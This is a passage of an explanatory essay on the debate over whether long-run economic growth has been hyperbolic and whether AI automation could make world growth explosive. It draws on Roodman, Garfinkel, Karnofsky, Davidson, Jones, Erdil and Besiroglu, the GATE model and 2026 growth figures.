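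Roodman checked whether errors in the early data mattered by raising or lowering all the old figures together. The median explosion date moved only to 2043 or 2050. But this doesn't test the effect of an error at a single date. The small change also suggests that the modern figures largely determine the result, which is part of Garfinkel's complaint.

Garfinkel next argued that even if the early figures are right, they show little sign of steady acceleration. He fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700 and got an exponent, equivalent to Roodman's B, between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so growth in that period may have been exponential. Fitting a curve to the whole record gives a clearly positive B, but so would a history with no growth until 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards.

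Roodman replied that a good statistical test can detect such a false fit, because the errors would come in long runs above and below the curve. This is a fair defence of the method, but it counts against his own model, whose errors do come in runs. His stronger reply was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's theory, when any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above zero was the more important question.

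The last part of the argument is that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct change. Garfinkel pointed out that earlier economies ran on plants and muscle power, moved goods and news no faster than wind or animals could carry them, and did almost no organised research. He found it hard to believe that one equation with fixed constants could describe both kinds of economy. Kremer's theory, pushed to an extreme, implies that hunter-gatherers as numerous as people today would soon innovate faster than the modern world does.

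Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely, unless something caused them all to change together. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are better, looks more like continuous acceleration than a switch from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same, and that crops from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in that period.

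Roodman came to think it quite plausible that growth accelerates in bursts. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the accelerating pattern in his own writing on AI, called the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit for it in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Garfinkel's critique removes much of the support for a smooth curve, but it doesn't show that growth will stay steady. He thought that two past jumps in growth made a third more likely than not at some point.

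### What would settle the question?

Garfinkel proposed testing whether growth was hyperbolic by estimating the exponent from accurate population data for 5000 BCE to 1700, with a realistic treatment of random shocks. If growth was hyperbolic, the exponent should not be significantly below 0.5. This test needs population figures that aren't derived from the same few guesses.

Archaeologists can estimate a region's past population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains found there. Garfinkel found that these records tend to show bursts of growth, which archaeologists often connect with the start of intensive farming. The bursts look like a series of phases, but Christiano warned that people who change their way of life also leave different remains, and that hyperbolic growth with random disturbances would produce bursts too. He thought China's long population record was the most useful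 single source.

Future growth could also provide evidence. On the hyperbolic reading, growth should speed up as the economy gets larger, without any special event, so each further doubling of output at around 3% a year would count against it. The phase reading allows growth to stay steady until a new phase begins. A sudden acceleration caused by AI would fit both, since it could be a late return to the old curve or the start of another phase.

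## Could AI make economic growth accelerate again?

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of blog posts called "Most Important Century", arguing from the history of growth that AI might soon transform the world. One post, *This Can't Go On*, argues that growth of a few percent a year is only a couple of centuries old and cannot last. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concluded that growth at this rate must eventually give way to stagnation, explosion or collapse.

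The arithmetic is correct, but the limit it sets is thousands of years away, and growth that faded slowly from now on would also stay within it. The case for an explosion comes from another post, *The Duplicator*, in which Karnofsky imagined a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of goods, every 10 units are enough to make one more copy, and the group's ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. In the second year there are 110 people, who produce 1.05 units each. Each person now produces enough to make slightly more copies than before, so the population grows faster every year. AI systems that could do what people do would have the same effect, restoring the loop between ideas, output and people that smaller families broke.

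Karnofsky's argument depends only partly on the historical curve. The suggestion that growth is on course for infinity this century extrapolates Roodman's fit and is no stronger than that fit, but the claim that copyable workers would speed up growth comes from economic theory. In his later note on Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepted that if better data showed no long acceleration, the theory would still stand but with less support. He also used history to answer people who demand exceptional evidence for any break with steady growth. Hanson's separate phases support that answer nearly as well as a smooth curve does, since both show that growth has changed pace before.

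### Davidson's report

Tom Davidson set out the theory at length in his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. He asked whether explosive growth, which he defined as gross world product growing by more than 30% a year, could happen by 2100. At 30% a year, output doubles about every 2.6 years.

Davidson gave three arguments that AI could make growth accelerate again. The first replaces people with AI in theories of very long-run growth, such as Kremer's. The second uses models that economists built to explain modern, steady growth. Most of these also produce explosive growth once machines can substitute well enough for workers, and they don't rely on ancient data, so Garfinkel's critique doesn't apply to them. The third is an argument from ignorance. If nobody knows why growth sped up, or why it then held steady, 120 years of steady growth is not enough to rule out another change.

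Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Whether AI would change that depends on what has kept growth steady. The usual forecasting models, like Solow's, assume steady technological progress without explaining it. Many models meant to explain steady growth produce it only if some constant has exactly the right value.

Davidson gave about a 75% probability to an explanation of steady growth like Charles Jones's, in which growing numbers of researchers roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If that is right, a large supply of AI researchers could speed growth up. In 2020 the economist Pietro Peretto proposed a different balancing force, in which growth attracts new firms that spread research spending more thinly and so keep growth steady. Davidson found some of the model's implications hard to believe, including that the number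 of firms would have to grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. But if such a force does exist, it might also offset part of AI's effect.

He put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He got this lower bound by multiplying the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (over 30%) by the chance that explosive growth follows (over one-third). Elsewhere in the report, he estimates the chance of explosive growth at about 30%. But all the economists in the survey he cites thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, though the survey gave them no information about AI.

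### What changes when machines replace workers

Today, each extra machine adds less output than the last unless there are also more people to use them. A company that buys a second laptop for every employee gains very little. If AI could do the employees' work too, the company could buy more labor along with more laptops, and output would rise in proportion to what it spent.

The simplest model of such an economy is

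output = A × K

where K is capital, now including AI workers, and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

0.25A − 0.05

If A is 0.3, $100 of capital produces $30 of goods a year, and the economy grows 2.5% a year. If A is 1.5, the same capital produces $150 of goods a year, paying for itself in eight months, and the economy grows 32.5% a year.

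Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth in this model. If AI workers and their equipment cost so much that A stays at 0.3, the economy grows at an ordinary pace even though nobody works. Growth at 32.5% is still exponential, because the rate stays the same as the economy gets bigger.

For growth to keep accelerating, A must rise too, and research is what raises it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023, revised 2024), gives a simple test. It uses an American estimate that raising research effort by 1% eventually raises technology by about 0.32%. (This is the inverse of Roodman's 3%.) If AI means that every physical input can be accumulated, then raising all those inputs by 1% raises output by 1% directly and by another 0.32% through better technology. The total is 1.32, and growth accelerates because this is above 1. If people remain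 necessary and only capital accumulates, the direct effect is about 0.3 and the total is 0.62, which is too low for growth to accelerate.

On these figures, growth would accelerate even if AI didn't make ideas any easier to find. The direct effect could fall from 1 to 0.68, perhaps because land or minerals ran short, before growth stopped accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered an economy in which technology never improves and growth comes only from adding digital workers. They calculated that output would grow by more than 30% a year if a digital worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on AI chip prices at the time and a middle estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that cost, investing 20% of output would be enough, and many countries have invested that much. But if the brain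 does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of expert estimates, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all its output. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of a digital worker, and according to the review, chip prices halve about every two and a half years.

### Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked economists to review Davidson's report. One of them, Benjamin Jones, had written about AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, Benjamin Jones thought growth of 30% very unlikely.

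Jones objected to the way Davidson used history. Growth had risen tenfold before, from 0.3% to 3%, so Davidson saw some precedent for another tenfold rise, to 30%. Jones pointed out that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting figure. If early growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% plausible. History firmly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that this weakened his argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. His reply is a good reason not to rule out 30%, but it doesn't make growth that fast more likely.

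Jones also pointed out that after 25 years of 30% annual growth, people would be roughly 1,000 times as rich, while average American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. New equipment would have to replace old equipment very quickly, and the owners and workers who stood to lose would resist. Davidson suggested that an easier route would be to produce more of the kinds of goods that already exist. If everyone in the world consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, output per person would rise a hundredfold. Doing that in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year. Jones answered that countries are often poor because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and Davidson's report did not explain how AI would fix those problems.

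Jones and Davidson ended somewhat closer together than they began. Jones said that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, since a century of it would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

### Bottlenecks

Jones's main objection was that an economy's output is limited most by the tasks it does badly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of American GDP to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up economic growth. Jones expected AI to run into the same problem in both production and research, where it may take years to test a theory by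 experiment.

A small formula shows how this works. Suppose AI can do 90% of the economy's tasks and people must do the rest:

output = 1/(0.9/a + 0.1/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of work done on the automated tasks and on the others. Both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI raises a to 10 while b stays at 1, output rises to 5.3. Raising a to 100 brings output to 9.2, and output stays below 10 however large a becomes.

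That limit assumes that b stays at 1. But if the people who used to do the 90% of the work that AI now does can all move to the remaining tasks, b rises tenfold and the limit becomes 100. The table applies the same formula to other shares.

| Tasks AI cannot do | Greatest rise if workers stay put | Greatest rise if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold |

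These limits apply to the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how long output takes to rise. A tenfold rise over nine years is growth of about 30% a year, while the same rise over fifty years is less than 5% a year. So a bottleneck doesn't rule out a short period of explosive growth, but growth can't continue at that pace unless AI gets past the bottleneck.

The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold rise using an elasticity of two-thirds and assuming workers didn't switch tasks. On a similar formula, Jones's answer corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, which support Davidson's figure over Jones's. But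 those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers in today's economy, which is not quite the same as substitution between tasks, and nobody has observed an economy in which half the tasks became almost free.

### Other obstacles

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections and rated five "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth if AI could do most or all human work.

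They took regulation seriously, because training advanced AI needs large computing facilities that governments can find and control. However, any country that restricted AI would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military power, so they expected controls to be only partly effective, as nuclear arms control has been. They also pointed to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans for decades, and by the 1840s the government had abandoned them. The example is of limited help because Britain was trying to keep its machines from foreigners while using them freely itself, whereas Jones was worried about doctors, lawyers and public employees blocking AI in their own countries. Davidson replied that one region that allowed full automation would be enough, because it would soon outgrow the others.

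The review concludes that output could grow at least a hundredfold before land or solar energy ran out, which would take about 18 years at 30% a year. Buildings and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight supplies about a thousand times the energy people use. It is less clear how fast anyone could build the mines, factories and power stations. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so at 30% the whole world economy would have to grow twice as fast as China's did at its peak.

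Automation might also come slowly, particularly for physical work. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would mean growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu thought 30 to 40 years was about the longest plausible delay. They added that, with bottlenecks, most of the gain comes when the last tasks are automated, so growth could stay ordinary for a long time and then rise very fast.

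Two other objections assume that people will keep doing some of the work. If AI systems remain unreliable, people will have to supervise them. People may also prefer that humans do some things, as chess fans still watch human champions although computers play better. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, and the elasticity were as low as one-third, output could still rise eightfold.

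The review concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. Its introduction gives even odds that both the automation and the explosive growth will happen, which is a stronger claim than its arguments support. Even if each of the nine obstacles is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be large. But the obstacles tend to be correlated, because AI clever enough to get around one could probably get around others.

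### A model of the transition

Most of these arguments concern an economy that AI has already transformed. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built a model called GATE to simulate the transition to such an economy. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth in the model took off sooner than they had expected. With the standard settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of the economy's tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

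They then added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers cannot switch to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks and became explosive at around full automation.

GATE's standard settings also give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. This is largely because the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The largest project they mention, OpenAI's Stargate, was worth $500 billion. Adding the first two brakes lowered investment only to about 15% of world output, and they could not fully explain the remaining gap. Investors may have been too cautious, or they may have seen obstacles that the model omits, such as the cost of robots and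 the time businesses take to adopt new technology. The model also omits some things that would speed growth up, including general technological progress. Potlogea and Ho concluded that confidence either way is hard to justify.

### The evidence so far

For the feedback loop to work, output must fund more AI, AI must produce more ideas, and those ideas must raise output. As of late 2026, the first step is clearly happening. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reported that AI investment was strong enough to offset an energy shock from war in the Middle East. But building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside them is productive.

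There is also direct evidence that AI can do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were speeding up AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks involved in running finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day, so the cost of digital labour still matters.

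These figures support the premise that AI can take over research work. Karnofsky thought fully automating research would be enough for explosive growth, even if people still made the goods. But the 46% is a success rate on fairly short tasks at one AI company, which is a different measure from GATE's 40% of all tasks in the economy. Research on AI may also be easier to automate than research that needs laboratories or clinical trials.

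The effect on output is much harder to find. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) figures for world growth as 3.5% in 2025, 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. The 2027 figure is far below GATE's 23%. The IMF also modelled a case in which AI investment pays off unusually well, which put world output only 0.6% above the main forecast by 2029, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026). The same article notes that AI has made particular tasks much more efficient but has so far had little effect on national statistics.

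Growth of about 3% counts against forecasts of an early take-off, but it doesn't settle the longer-term debate. Jones would expect such growth because of bottlenecks, and Erdil and Besiroglu would expect it because most of the gain comes near the end of automation. They would disagree much more about an economy in which AI could do around half of all tasks. Jones's calculation allows a one-off gain of about 50%, while growth in GATE exceeds 10% a year before that point, even with all the model's features that slow growth turned on.
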